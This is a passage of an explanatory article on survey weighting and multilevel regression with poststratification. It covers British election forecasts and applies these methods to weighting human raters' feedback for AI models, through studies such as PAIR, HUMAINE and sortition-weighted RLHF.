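Suppose 80 percent of a group's ten respondents support the proposal. The overall mean is 50 percent, the response variance is 0.25, and the between-group standard deviation is 0.1. The group's own data get a weight of 10/0.25 = 40 and the overall mean gets 1/0.1² = 100, so the estimate is (40 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5)/140, or about 59 percent. With the same level of support, the estimate would be 74 percent for 100 respondents and about 79 percent for 1,000.

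Partial pooling makes a small group's estimate more stable by moving it toward everyone else's, which helps when the group's few respondents are unrepresentative by chance. *Introduction to Mister P* describes a survey with only ten Hispanic respondents, none of whom agree with a statement. An ordinary regression would put agreement among all Hispanic people at zero, while a multilevel one would put it somewhat below average. But pooling distorts estimates most for small groups with unusual opinions. If the group in the numerical example really is 80 percent in favor, the estimate of 59 percent is 21 points too low.

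The loss is smaller if the groups are known to differ widely. With a between-group standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the estimate for the same ten people is 73 percent. The regression can also pull a group toward a better target than the overall mean. *Introduction to Mister P* does this for small states by including each state's past Republican vote, so that the estimate for Vermont draws more on states that vote like it. Gao and colleagues designed models that pull the estimate for each age band toward the neighboring band. In their simulations, this reduced errors when older people were underrepresented.

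Direct evidence that MRP beats simpler weighting for estimating a population average is limited. *Survey Statistics*, a series on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports a search that found no study comparing all three of the raw average, classical poststratification and MRP on this task. In an older simulation, poststratification was usually much better than the raw average. The case for MRP is clearer for small areas and groups, where the alternatives have too few respondents to work with.

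### Many parties and several questions

With two parties, a single probability describes each cell. With six, each cell has six vote shares that must add up to 100 percent, so 250 cells contain 1,500 shares. Pollsters usually replace the yes-or-no regression with a multinomial one. Each party $l$ gets its own baseline and effects, which add up to a score $f_l$ in each cell, and the vote shares are

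$$P(l) = \frac{e^{f_l}}{\sum_m e^{f_m}}$$

New parties are also hard to forecast, because past results are normally a pollster's best guide to where a party is strong. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon, 2019) studies the 2015 Spanish election, in which Podemos and Ciudadanos won 69 and 40 of the 350 seats after holding none in the previous parliament. It estimates where each party was strong from a survey of about 17,500 people instead of from earlier elections. It fits a multinomial model to 8,424 cells and weights the predictions by census counts in each province.

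The Spanish forecast combined a local model with national polls in two steps. The local model generated many possible sets of provincial results, and the sets whose national totals were closer to the polls then received more weight. The two old parties and Podemos won close to their most likely number of seats in the forecast, but Ciudadanos won fewer seats than was likely under the model. The method can produce a forecast for a party with no history, but the Spanish result is mixed evidence that such a forecast is reliable.

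Separate polls on two questions can't establish how many people hold a particular combination of opinions. If 60 percent of people want short answers and 60 percent want warnings about risks, the share who want both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. This matters for preference groups, which consist of people with similar combinations of wishes. *Multivariate MRP* (Goplerud and Auslen, 2025) treats every combination of answers as one option in a single multinomial model. A question about party with three options and a policy question with two become one question with six options. After poststratification, a pollster can estimate, for example, how many Democrats in each state oppose a policy.

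Goplerud and Auslen expected separate regressions for each combination of answers to do worse than a joint model, because they can't share information between combinations. In their tests on opinion within US parties, the joint model performed about as well as older two-stage methods and had more room to improve with added predictors. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a developer would have to choose a few questions that matter most.

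Gaps in census data can also limit what pollsters can estimate. Privacy rules often prevent statistical offices from publishing detailed tables for small areas, and few censuses ask about party loyalty. A pollster may know how many old people and how many religious people live in a town but not how many people are both. Pollsters usually assume that the attributes are unrelated, or take the relationship between them from a national survey. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates across all joint tables that match the published totals.

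Suppose half a town is old and half is religious, and support for a proposal is as follows.

| | Religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 40% |
| Young | 50% | 20% |

The town's support is lowest, at 45 percent, if no old people are religious, and highest, at 55 percent, if all of them are. Assuming that age and religion are unrelated gives 50 percent. The range exists only because religion makes a bigger difference among the old (50 points) than among the young (30 points). If support among old people who are not religious were 60 percent, the difference would be 30 points in both groups, and every possible table would give 55 percent.

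Marbach tested the method on four Swiss referendums, combining the census table of age, gender and education with separate data on the parties' vote shares in each of the 26 cantons. In three of the four, every estimate within the bounds would have had a smaller average error than ordinary MRP using the census table alone. But the model assumed that party loyalty had the same effect at every age and education level, and the bounds widened substantially when Marbach dropped this assumption. In a second test, on support for same-sex marriage in US state senate districts, adding age hardly improved the estimates. An additional attribute is worth adding mainly when it strongly predicts opinion.

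### The British election of 2024

Before the British general election of July 2024, thirteen models forecast the winner in every constituency. Some were MRP polls with large samples, and others combined published polls. *Election prediction models* (Rosenbaum, 2024) compared all of them with the result, in which Labour won 412 seats.

| Forecast | Labour seats | Constituencies with the wrong winner |
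|---|---|---|
| Britain Predicts | 418 | 80 |
| More in Common | 430 | 83 |
| YouGov | 431 | 53 |
| Ipsos | 453 | 93 |
| Survation | 470 | 100 |
| Savanta | 516 | 134 |

All thirteen forecasts overestimated Labour's seats but correctly predicted a large majority. Savanta interviewed people in the middle of the campaign, so later changes of mind may explain part of its error. Britain Predicts, which combined published polls, came closest to Labour's total partly because its mistakes canceled out. It wrongly gave Labour 33 seats and missed 26 that the party won. YouGov missed the total by more but picked the winner correctly in the most seats.

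In *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, Survation's modeler, Hanretty (2024), explains what went wrong with the firm's model. It gave Labour 470 seats, with a 95 percent interval from 439 to 500, and the true figure was well outside that range. It also put Labour's vote share at 40.7 percent, when the party got 34.7. To find the source of the error, Hanretty reweighted the respondents to match the parties' actual vote shares and ran the model again, which then gave Labour about 406 seats.

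Hanretty concludes that the main failure was in estimating national support, not how that support varied between places. This holds for the seat totals, but in individual constituencies the reweighting cut the typical error in a party's vote share only from 5.6 to 5.1 percentage points, so most of the local error had other causes. The largest misses were mostly in seats with strong independent candidates, whose support a national model can hardly predict.

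MRP still did better than the traditional method, which adds each party's national change in vote share to its previous share in every constituency. With Survation's national figures, that method had a typical error of 7.6 points. Its estimate of 379 Labour seats was closer than MRP's, but it gave the Conservatives 195 seats when they won 121. Even with the correct national shares, its typical error was 7.1 points, against 5.1 for MRP. The regression and the census table therefore do seem to add information about individual constituencies.

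Survation's forecasts also tended to be too high where a party was weak and too low where it was strong. Too much partial pooling would produce this pattern. The pattern disappeared after the reweighting for the three parties with the most seats, but remained for the Greens and Reform UK, small or new parties whose past results were less useful for forecasting.

YouGov (2024) corrected for predictions that varied too little between constituencies with an algorithm it calls "unwinding", which spreads them out to match the typical pattern at earlier elections. YouGov credits the algorithm with several correct calls, but Hanretty suspects that it partly hides errors in a sample by introducing an opposite error. YouGov's success doesn't show whether unwinding helped, because its panel and model also differed from Survation's. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues found the reverse problem in Spain,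 where survey predictions varied too much between provinces and the size of the exaggeration changed from one survey to another. Even if unwinding helped in Britain, a similar correction could have made the Spanish forecast worse.

### Wales, Scotland and close races

Reform UK had become a major party by the time Wales and Scotland elected their parliaments in May 2026. YouGov's (2026) final MRP forecast for Wales put Plaid Cymru on 43 seats and Reform on 34. Its full Scottish forecast appeared in Holyrood's *SNP set for victory and Reform on track for second*. The results below come from Cavendish Consulting's *2026 Senedd Election* (2026) for Wales and Newswav's *Holyrood election 2026 was 'least proportional' Scotland has ever had* (2026) for Scotland. The Labour forecast for Wales is calculated by subtracting the other parties' forecast seats from the total of 96.

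| Party | Wales, forecast | Wales, result | Scotland, forecast | Scotland, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid Cymru or SNP | 43 | 43 | 62 | 58 |
| Reform UK | 34 | 34 | 19 | 17 |
| Labour | about 12 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Greens | 2 | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Conservatives | 4 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Liberal Democrats | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

The forecasts put about 3 of the 96 Welsh seats and 7 of the 129 Scottish seats with the wrong party. YouGov's *SNP on course for fifth term in office* (2026) forecast 56 to 66 seats for the SNP, which won 58. These are good results for elections with six competitive parties, and they show that fragmentation alone doesn't make MRP fail.

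The exact matches in Wales were probably partly luck. Earlier in the same campaign, YouGov's *Our latest projection continues to point to historic losses* (2026) put Reform ahead of Plaid by 37 seats to 36, with the Greens on seven. Opinion may have changed between the two forecasts, but two samples can also differ by chance. YouGov's forecasts were too low for the Conservatives in all three elections. They were forecast 102 seats and won 121 in 2024, 4 and won 7 in Wales, and 7 and won 12 in Scotland. The British Polling Council's *The performance of the polls in the 2024 general election* describes a long-term tendency for polls to understate the party's support, so this may be a lasting error that weighting has not removed.

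Small polling errors do matter more when the vote is fragmented. Britain's 2024 vote had an effective number of parties of about 4.5, and the vote shares in More in Common's *The Final MRP of Keir Starmer's Premiership* (2026) imply about 5.3. More in Common's September 2025 model showed the leading party less than 10 points ahead in 305 seats, nearly half of those in Great Britain. In almost 100 seats, at least three parties were within 10 points of the winner's share. More in Common warns against reading much into its figures for any single constituency.

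National seat totals are also sensitive to small changes in vote share. Reform had 31 percent of the vote and 373 seats in the September model, but 27 percent and 293 seats in the June 2026 model, a drop of four points and 80 seats. A party needs 326 seats for a majority. YouGov overstated Labour's share by four points in 2024, and an error of that size could decide whether a forecast shows a majority government.

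### Respondents who differ from their neighbors

All these methods assume that the respondents in a cell resemble the people in that cell who did not respond. When they don't, the estimate can be badly wrong even if the sample matches the census perfectly.

In the age example, suppose supporters of the proposal are one and a half times as likely to answer the survey as opponents of the same age. If 70 percent of young respondents are supporters, then only 61 percent of all young people are. Among old people, true support is 31 percent, compared with 40 percent among respondents. True support overall is then 43 percent. Poststratification improved the estimate from 61 to 52 percent, but the pollster still reports a majority that doesn't exist. Interviewing ten times as many people in the same way would give 52 percent again, with a smaller margin of error.

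Something similar may have happened in 2024. Savanta, We Think, JL Partners, Survation, Norstat, Opinium and Ipsos published final national polls that gave Labour between 37 and 41 percent. Together they interviewed about 14,400 people, and their average was 38.7 percent. Random sampling error on that many interviews would be about 0.8 points either way, but the average was 4 points too high. Averaging more polls can't remove an error that the polls share, and More in Common's *General Election 2024* notes that the whole industry had this problem and that none of the organisation's own campaign polls underestimated Labour.

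Besides nonresponse, another possible explanation is that some voters changed their minds at the last moment. Rosenbaum also suggests that forecasts of a landslide may have led Labour supporters to stay at home or vote for another party. Hanretty tested two other explanations with a faster version of Survation's model. Changing how sure people had to be that they would vote made almost no difference, and using only the most recent interviews did not lower Labour's share.

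Adding attributes to the cells can help if the right ones are available. Rosenbaum thinks the 2024 models may have given too little weight to religion as opposed to ethnicity. The models generally failed to predict the success of independent candidates who appealed mainly to Muslim voters, and twelve of the thirteen wrongly predicted that the Conservatives would lose Harrow East, which has a large Hindu population. If a cell combines Muslim and Hindu voters of the same age and ethnicity, it gives one average for two groups whose votes are shifting in different directions.

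Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, studied samples in which the chance of taking part depends directly on the answer, as it may on a social network that attracts mostly one party's supporters. They added a correction that the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng had developed for unbalanced data. It subtracts a constant from every cell's prediction on the scale of log-odds:

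$$\log\frac{n_1/N_1}{n_0/N_0}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of supporters and opponents in the sample, and $N_1$ and $N_0$ are their numbers in the population. The fraction measures how much more likely supporters are than opponents to take part. In the age example it should be 1.5, and dividing the odds of support in each age group by 1.5 gives the correct 61 and 31 percent.

In simulations with three options and up to 10,000 people per sample, ordinary MRP on such samples had an average bias 9.3 percentage points larger than with random sampling. The correction reduced this to 1.5 points. The uncertainty estimates improved less. Without the correction, intervals that should have contained the truth 90 percent of the time did so 45 percentage points less often than with random sampling, and the correction reduced this gap to 15 points. Larger samples tended to widen the gap because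 the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

The formula can also overcorrect when a sample is unbalanced in other ways. In the age example, the raw sample has 61 percent supporters and the population 43 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.1. Part of that gap comes from the surplus of young people, which poststratification already removes. Using 2.1 would correct for age twice and lower the estimate to 36 percent. Calculating the ratio from the age-weighted sample gives 1.45 and an estimate of 44 percent, close to the true value.

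The bigger limitation is that the pollster has to know the population's overall support in advance. Cerina and Duch took it from national forecasts for the 2020 US election and used their own Twitter data to estimate how each state would vote. They report that their state estimates were about as accurate as those of established poll aggregators. The correction works when national polls are good and local ones are scarce. In Britain in 2024 the national polls were wrong, and it would have carried their error into every constituency.

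### From voters to raters

Much of this applies directly to AI feedback. A developer who records raters' attributes can poststratify or rake their judgments, calculate an effective sample size, and use MRP for small cells. A multinomial model suits datasets such as Community Alignment, in which raters choose among four answers. Marbach's bounds could help with attributes such as religion, if the developer knows how common each religion is in the target population but not how common it is within each combination of age and education.

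Partial pooling needs more caution. A pollster who moves a small region's estimate toward the national average usually wants to forecast the total accurately. A developer may care about the small group itself, so it would be safer to report the group's raw figure and number of raters alongside the pooled estimate.

None of these methods changes the rule for combining judgments. In the mourning example, that rule shaped the chatbot's replies even when the pool of raters was right. Election results also depend on such a rule. In the June 2026 model, Reform wins 27 percent of the vote and 46 percent of the seats in Great Britain under constituency voting. A proportional system would give it about 27 percent of the seats.

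Elections also produce a count of what everyone chose, which AI feedback lacks. Hanretty could locate Survation's error only because the true vote shares became known the next day. A developer can test a reward model on held-out ratings, but those come from the same pool of raters and share its biases. The nearest substitute for an election result would be to have a random sample of the target population judge some of the same answers as the regular pool. This would be expensive and would require repeated attempts to reach people who ignore the first invitation. A large difference between the two groups within the same cells would reveal bias that weighting misses. The sample would also supply the outside figure that Cerina and Duch's correction requires.

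The target population is also harder to describe. A census counts a country's adults by age, gender, education and region. Nobody publishes comparable counts for a chatbot's users, who live in many countries and change from month to month. Even a company that knows its users' countries may not know their education or religion. The developer also has to decide whether the feedback should represent current users, all adults in the countries served, or everyone the answers might affect, and each choice gives different weights.

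Finally, voters choose from a short, fixed list. The 20,000 or so respondents in a British MRP poll all answer the same question about the same parties, so the few answers in each cell contribute to one estimate. AI raters see different answers to thousands of prompts. In PRISM, they write the prompts themselves, so there is no repeated question whose answers could be poststratified.

A developer could get closer to the pollster's situation by asking about kinds of answers instead of individual ones, as the Community Alignment survey did with its two value dimensions. The developer could then treat choices on different prompts as measures of the same preference and use MRP to estimate each cell's preference on each dimension. The estimate would cover only the dimensions the researchers thought to include, and it would be valid only if a person who prefers traditional values in travel advice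 also prefers them in a reply about grief.

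## Survey weighting tested on AI feedback

Weighting requires information about the respondents, and AI developers publish little about their raters. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, recommend that developers define a target population, recruit raters by quota and record their attributes, so that the ratings can be poststratified later. They also note that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Tests of survey weighting have therefore relied on simulated raters, public research data such as PRISM, or newly recruited participants.

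### Copying judgments from missing raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested one of the simplest corrections, copying judgments from underrepresented raters until the training data match the population. The developer calculates each group's poststratification weight, multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each judgment that many times.

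In the mourning example, the four groups' weights are 0.57, 1.5, 2.5 and 5. Doubling and rounding them gives 1, 3, 5 and 10. The practical reply then wins 60 percent of comparisons, close to the correct 62 percent and far from the original 79. A developer could avoid the rounding error by weighting each comparison in the training objective instead of copying it.

Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 tweets, each judged by 15 people for offensive language and for hate speech. For each tweet, they took 12 of the judgments and calculated the share of people who said yes. They then simulated a population with two equally common types of rater. Type A raters' probability of saying yes was 5 to 30 percentage points below that share, and type B raters' was above it by the same amount.

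A balanced dataset had six judgments of each type per tweet. One unbalanced dataset had six type A judgments and three type B judgments per tweet, and another had nine and three. If type A's "yes" rate is 30 points below the original share and type B's is 30 points above it, the unbalanced datasets understate the population's "yes" rate by 10 and 15 points, respectively. PAIR started with the first unbalanced dataset and copied each type B judgment once.

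The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset. For offensive language, the model trained on PAIR's data predicted the original shares about as well as the model trained on balanced data. The errors of the other two models grew as the gap between the two types of rater widened. But F1 scores, which count each prediction only as yes or no, hardly differed between datasets, because a 10-point error changes a yes to a no only for tweets near the dividing line. Correcting the pool did not change the winner in the mourning example either.

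PAIR did not improve predictions of hate speech on the full set of tweets. When the types were 10 to 20 points from the original share, even the balanced data produced larger errors than the other datasets. Eckman and colleagues blame the rarity of hate speech, which made up about 17 percent of the judgments, and the design of their simulation.

Their formula for the error suggests a more specific reason. It compares each prediction with the original share of yes answers, not with the average of the two simulated types. Suppose nobody originally called a tweet hate speech, and type A should be 20 points below that share and type B 20 points above it. Type A's rate can't go below zero, so type A raters say yes 0 percent of the time and type B raters 20 percent. The simulated population's true rate is 10 percent, but a model that predicts 10 percent gets an error of 10 points. A model trained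 on the pool of six type A and three type B raters would predict about 7 percent and appear more accurate.

This problem disappears for tweets with an original share between 40 and 60 percent. When the researchers repeated the experiment on those tweets, PAIR improved the predicted probabilities for both offensive language and hate speech.

The simulation favored weighting because a rater's type was the only cause of group differences, and the researchers knew everyone's type. A real developer would have to weight by attributes such as age, which may explain little of how raters differ. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the bias. Copying judgments also adds no information. PAIR's data expands 9 real judgments per tweet to 12 by copying,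 but by Kish's formula those 12 are worth only about 8 equally weighted ones.

### A leaderboard weighted to the census

HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 chatbots, comes closer to a pollster's full method. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for it. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and would benefit if developers decided they needed more carefully recruited raters. The data are public, so other researchers can check the analysis.

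The sample covered 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in Britain. Petrova and colleagues aimed to recruit similar numbers from each group rather than match population shares. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots. After at least three turns, the participant chose the better chatbot or declared a tie, once overall and once for each of four qualities. This produced 119,890 judgments, or about 24,000 for each of the five questions.

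The statistical model is a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which extends Bradley-Terry to allow ties and differences between groups. For a particular rater, the advantage of chatbot $i$ over chatbot $j$ is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\big(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j\big), \qquad \Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the chatbot's baseline skill, and each $u_i$ is an adjustment for one of the rater's groups. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the sum of three adjustments on the same scale as a single one. The chances of a win, a tie and a loss for chatbot $i$ are then

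$$p_{\text{win}} = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad p_{\text{loss}} = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

The parameter $\nu$ controls how often people declare a tie. For two evenly matched chatbots, the chance of a tie is $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so $\nu = 0.22$ gives 10 percent and $\nu = 3.7$ gives 65 percent. Participants declared ties about 10 percent of the time when choosing an overall winner and 65 percent of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Most of their conversations probably gave them little reason to prefer either chatbot on safety.

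Partial pooling applies to all the group adjustments. The age adjustments share a spread $\tau$, which the model estimates from the data, and ethnicity and politics each have their own spread. Before any data are seen, the expected value of $\tau$ is about 1/12. A single adjustment of that size would move an even contest by only about two percentage points, so large group differences need strong support from the data.

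The adjustments for each attribute are centered on zero, which means that $\theta_i$ gives every group equal weight regardless of its size. Poststratification replaces the equal weights with population shares $w_g$:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_g w_g^{\text{age}} u_{i,g}^{\text{age}} + \sum_g w_g^{\text{eth}} u_{i,g}^{\text{eth}} + \sum_g w_g^{\text{pol}} u_{i,g}^{\text{pol}}\right)$$

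Petrova and colleagues call all these shares census weights, but neither country's census asks about party support, so the political shares presumably come from another source. They use the adjusted skills to calculate how many points each chatbot would win in a tournament against all the others, with a tie worth half a point.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, came first with a probability of 95.6 percent. Age divided participants most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants also declared ties slightly more often, at 12.5 percent compared with 9.7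 percent for the youngest.

Some of these shifts in rank must be due to chance, because many lower-ranked chatbots had nearly equal scores. But the groups had similar numbers of participants, so chance alone doesn't explain why the shifts were about twice as large for age. The order of the other two attributes, ethnicity and politics, is less certain. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which covers an earlier release with 27 chatbots, describes moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and low disagreement between political ones. Prolific also reports that group differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top rankings.

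The model adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, and assumes that combinations of them have no extra effect. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. Combinations accounted for 7 to 50 percent of the variation between cells, depending on the country and the pair of attributes, but the largest deviation in the United States was only 2 percentage points. In Britain it was 8.5 points, for ethnicity and politics together, where some cells were very small. Only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK. The check covers only how often people declare a tie, so it doesn't show whether people with particular combinations of attributes prefer different chatbots.

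HUMAINE shows that a large preference study can combine partial pooling with poststratification. It doesn't show how much poststratification helps, because Petrova and colleagues don't report the ranking without it. All the participants came from Prolific, so, as with PRISM, they may not resemble other people in their groups.

### Averaging scores or probabilities

HUMAINE averages the group effects before it converts scores into probabilities, whereas MRP, as pollsters use it, predicts a probability for each cell and then averages. The results can differ. Suppose one chatbot has an advantage of 2 in one group and −1 in another group of the same size, on the ordinary Bradley-Terry scale. (HUMAINE's formula counts $\eta$ double, so the same advantages there would be 1 and −0.5.)

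| | Advantage | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 2 | 88.1% |
| Second group | −1 | 26.9% |
| Average of the probabilities | | 57.5% |
| Average of the advantages, then converted | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The chatbot would win 57.5 percent of votes in this population. The 62.2 percent is the chance that an imaginary person with average preferences would choose it. With unequal groups, the two methods can produce different winners, as they do in the earlier 70/30 example.

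Both calculations can be justified. Averaging probabilities estimates how people would vote, while averaging scores is closer to measuring average satisfaction, an objective that Shirali and colleagues defend. Choosing whether to average before or after converting scores to probabilities is therefore also a choice of combining rule. HUMAINE's results look like predicted votes because they count expected wins and ties, but to predict votes, the averaging should come after the conversion.

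Averaging scores requires only the separate population shares for age, ethnicity and politics, because the three group effects are additive. Averaging probabilities would require the number of people with each combination of the three, which statistical offices don't publish.

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging advantages probably made little difference to the leaderboard. For two equal groups with advantages of 0.6 and 0.2, the first method gives 59.8 percent and the second gives 59.9 percent. The choice would matter much more for questions on which groups hold strong and opposite preferences, such as whether a chatbot should offer religious consolation.

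### A lottery for raters

PAIR and HUMAINE keep every rater's judgments and adjust how much those judgments count. Citizens' assemblies instead use sortition, a lottery that picks a small panel to resemble the population. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, applies sortition to the raters in PRISM. The method's original name was Democratic Preference Optimization, or DemPO.

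They set quotas for seven attributes, based on the US adult population. The panel could deviate from each target by 10 percent of its value, so a group that makes up half the population had to have between 45 and 55 percent of the seats. Many different panels of 145 people meet these quotas. The algorithm assigns each possible panel a probability. These probabilities make the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

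The researchers used this lottery in two ways. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel of 145 raters and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "Soft Panel", they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each one by their chance of being drawn.

Suppose a pool has three young raters and one old one, and a panel of two must include one of each. The old rater is on every panel, and each young rater has a one-in-three chance. Soft weighting gives the old rater half of the total weight and splits the other half among the three young raters. A single panel gives that half to one young rater. Across all possible panels, however, every rater has the same average influence as under soft weighting. In general, if $L_i$ is the average training loss on rater $i$'s comparisons, $\pi_i$ the chance of selection, $S$ the panel drawn and $k$ its size, then

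$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

The left side is the expected objective for a randomly drawn panel, and the right side is the objective for the weighted pool.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes with DPO. They evaluated the models using a constitution of 75 clauses that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked five models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions, repeating the ranking five times. The table gives the results for the largest models, which have 8 billion parameters. All four fine-tuned models trained for the same number of steps, so those with fewer comparisons made more passes through their data.

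| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Average number of rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US-representative sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the unweighted model, the Soft Panel model won 52.0 percent of the time (95 percent interval: 50.6 to 53.4 percent) and the Hard Panel model won 61.8 percent (60.2 to 63.4 percent). The five models finished in the same order at all three sizes, and the gaps were largest at the largest size.

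### Why the small panel did better

The researchers conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the values of a representative public. But the Hard Panel and the Soft Panel have the same expected objective, and both meet the quotas. Representativeness therefore can't explain why the Hard Panel beat the unweighted model by a much wider margin than the Soft Panel did. At most, it explains the Soft Panel's gain of two percentage points.

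Even that small gain has another possible cause. In the unweighted training, people who rated more answers count for more. The Soft Panel objective removes this effect by averaging each rater's comparisons before applying the weight. Training a model with all 1,394 raters weighted equally, regardless of demographics, would show how much of the gain comes from this change alone.

The Hard Panel may have benefited from a lucky draw. The equation describes the average over all possible panels, but the researchers trained on only one, and even a random sample of 145 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The reported intervals don't account for this risk, because they come from resampling the questions, not the panels. Getting the same order at three model sizes doesn't rule out luck either if all three used the same panel. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*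 (2026), which also uses PRISM, presents preliminary evidence that a jury's composition can substantially change the outcome, especially when its members disagree.

Repetition may also explain the result. Both models trained on small groups of raters beat both models trained on the whole pool, and they were trained on each comparison many more times. This may have given them a more pronounced style that the judge favored. The researchers partly tested this by training the Hard Panel model for fewer steps, until its parameters had changed about as much as the unweighted model's. It still came first with nearly the same score, but it had passed through its data about 12 times, compared with twice for the full pool.

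The panel's quotas also described US adults, but the lottery drew from raters in many countries, and only 56 of the 145 chosen were in the United States. Another 27 were in Britain. If closeness to the US public were the main cause of success, the model trained on PRISM's own US-representative sample should have had an advantage, but the Hard Panel model beat it 57.6 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2, rather than people, ranked the answers. Its rankings were mostly consistent when it judged the same answers again, but this doesn't show that the public would agree with them. Also, the constitution is a list of widely supported rules, so a model could follow it closely and still serve a minority badly.

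A better test would draw about 20 panels by sortition and another 20 of the same size at random, and train a model on each. If the sortition panels usually produced better models than the random ones, the quotas would explain the benefit. If both kinds of panel did better than the full pool, the benefit would come from some effect of training on few raters. The ICML version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested other panel sizes and weightings and a second preference dataset. It is more cautious than the original, calling the benefit "useful but dataset-dependent", and reports that the Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel would discard much higher-quality data.

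### Groups simulated by a model

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate the groups instead of reweighting real raters. They wanted to predict how a country's population would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. For each question, a model starts with age and gender and adds whichever of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant. The method lists every combination and estimates its share of the population by multiplying the published shares of the separate attributes. A model then removes combinations it considers implausible.

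For each remaining group, a model describes a fictional person and several perspectives that people in the group might hold. Another model predicts an answer distribution for each perspective. The method averages these distributions within each group, then combines the group averages using either population weights or equal weights.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 combinations of country and survey question. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, where 0 means they are identical.

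| Model that predicts the answers | Prompt names only the country | Groups with population weights | Groups with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

Simulating groups helped considerably, but weighting them by population made the predictions slightly worse. This would be strange in a poll, where ignoring group sizes introduces bias. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be less accurate for larger groups, so population weights gave more influence to the less accurate predictions.

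Equal weights can come close to the truth because errors cancel. Suppose 80 percent of a population belongs to a group with 60 percent support for a proposal, and the rest belong to a group with 30 percent support. True support is 54 percent. If the model wrongly predicts 80 percent for the large group and is right about the small one, population weights give 70 percent and equal weights give 55 percent. The equal-weight estimate is nearly correct, but it would fall to 45 percent if the model predicted the large group's support correctly.

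The population weights are also approximate, because multiplying each attribute's share assumes that the attributes are unrelated. Marbach's bounds avoid this assumption. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the plausibility filter may also remove real but unusual minorities.

They checked the simulated groups against individual survey records, which were available for 79 percent of the groups. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average error was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries, so some of the errors cancel when groups are combined. Writing only one perspective per group raised the group error to 0.381. Differences between people with the same demographic profile therefore matter even in a simulation, which fits the evidence that demographic labels predict individual raters poorly.

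Demographic Pluralism could suggest where people might disagree before a developer has collected any ratings. However, it predicts answers to survey questions, not judgments of chatbot replies. It can't reveal preferences that the underlying model hasn't learned, and it may repeat the model's stereotypes. Replacing the small model that wrote the perspectives with a much larger one made the predictions somewhat worse. Wu and colleagues warn that the method should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

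### A sketch of a reward model with MRP

Nobody appears to have published a reward model that uses all the steps of MRP. The following design combines parts of the methods above and has no test results.

A direct copy of the pollster's regression would fail. In a poll, belonging to a group can raise or lower support for a proposal. In a Bradley-Terry model, a group effect that raises the scores of both answers by the same amount cancels out. HUMAINE avoids this by estimating a separate adjustment for every chatbot, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has seen before. The group effects must therefore apply to features of the answers, such as length, caution or religious content. For rater $i$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ could be

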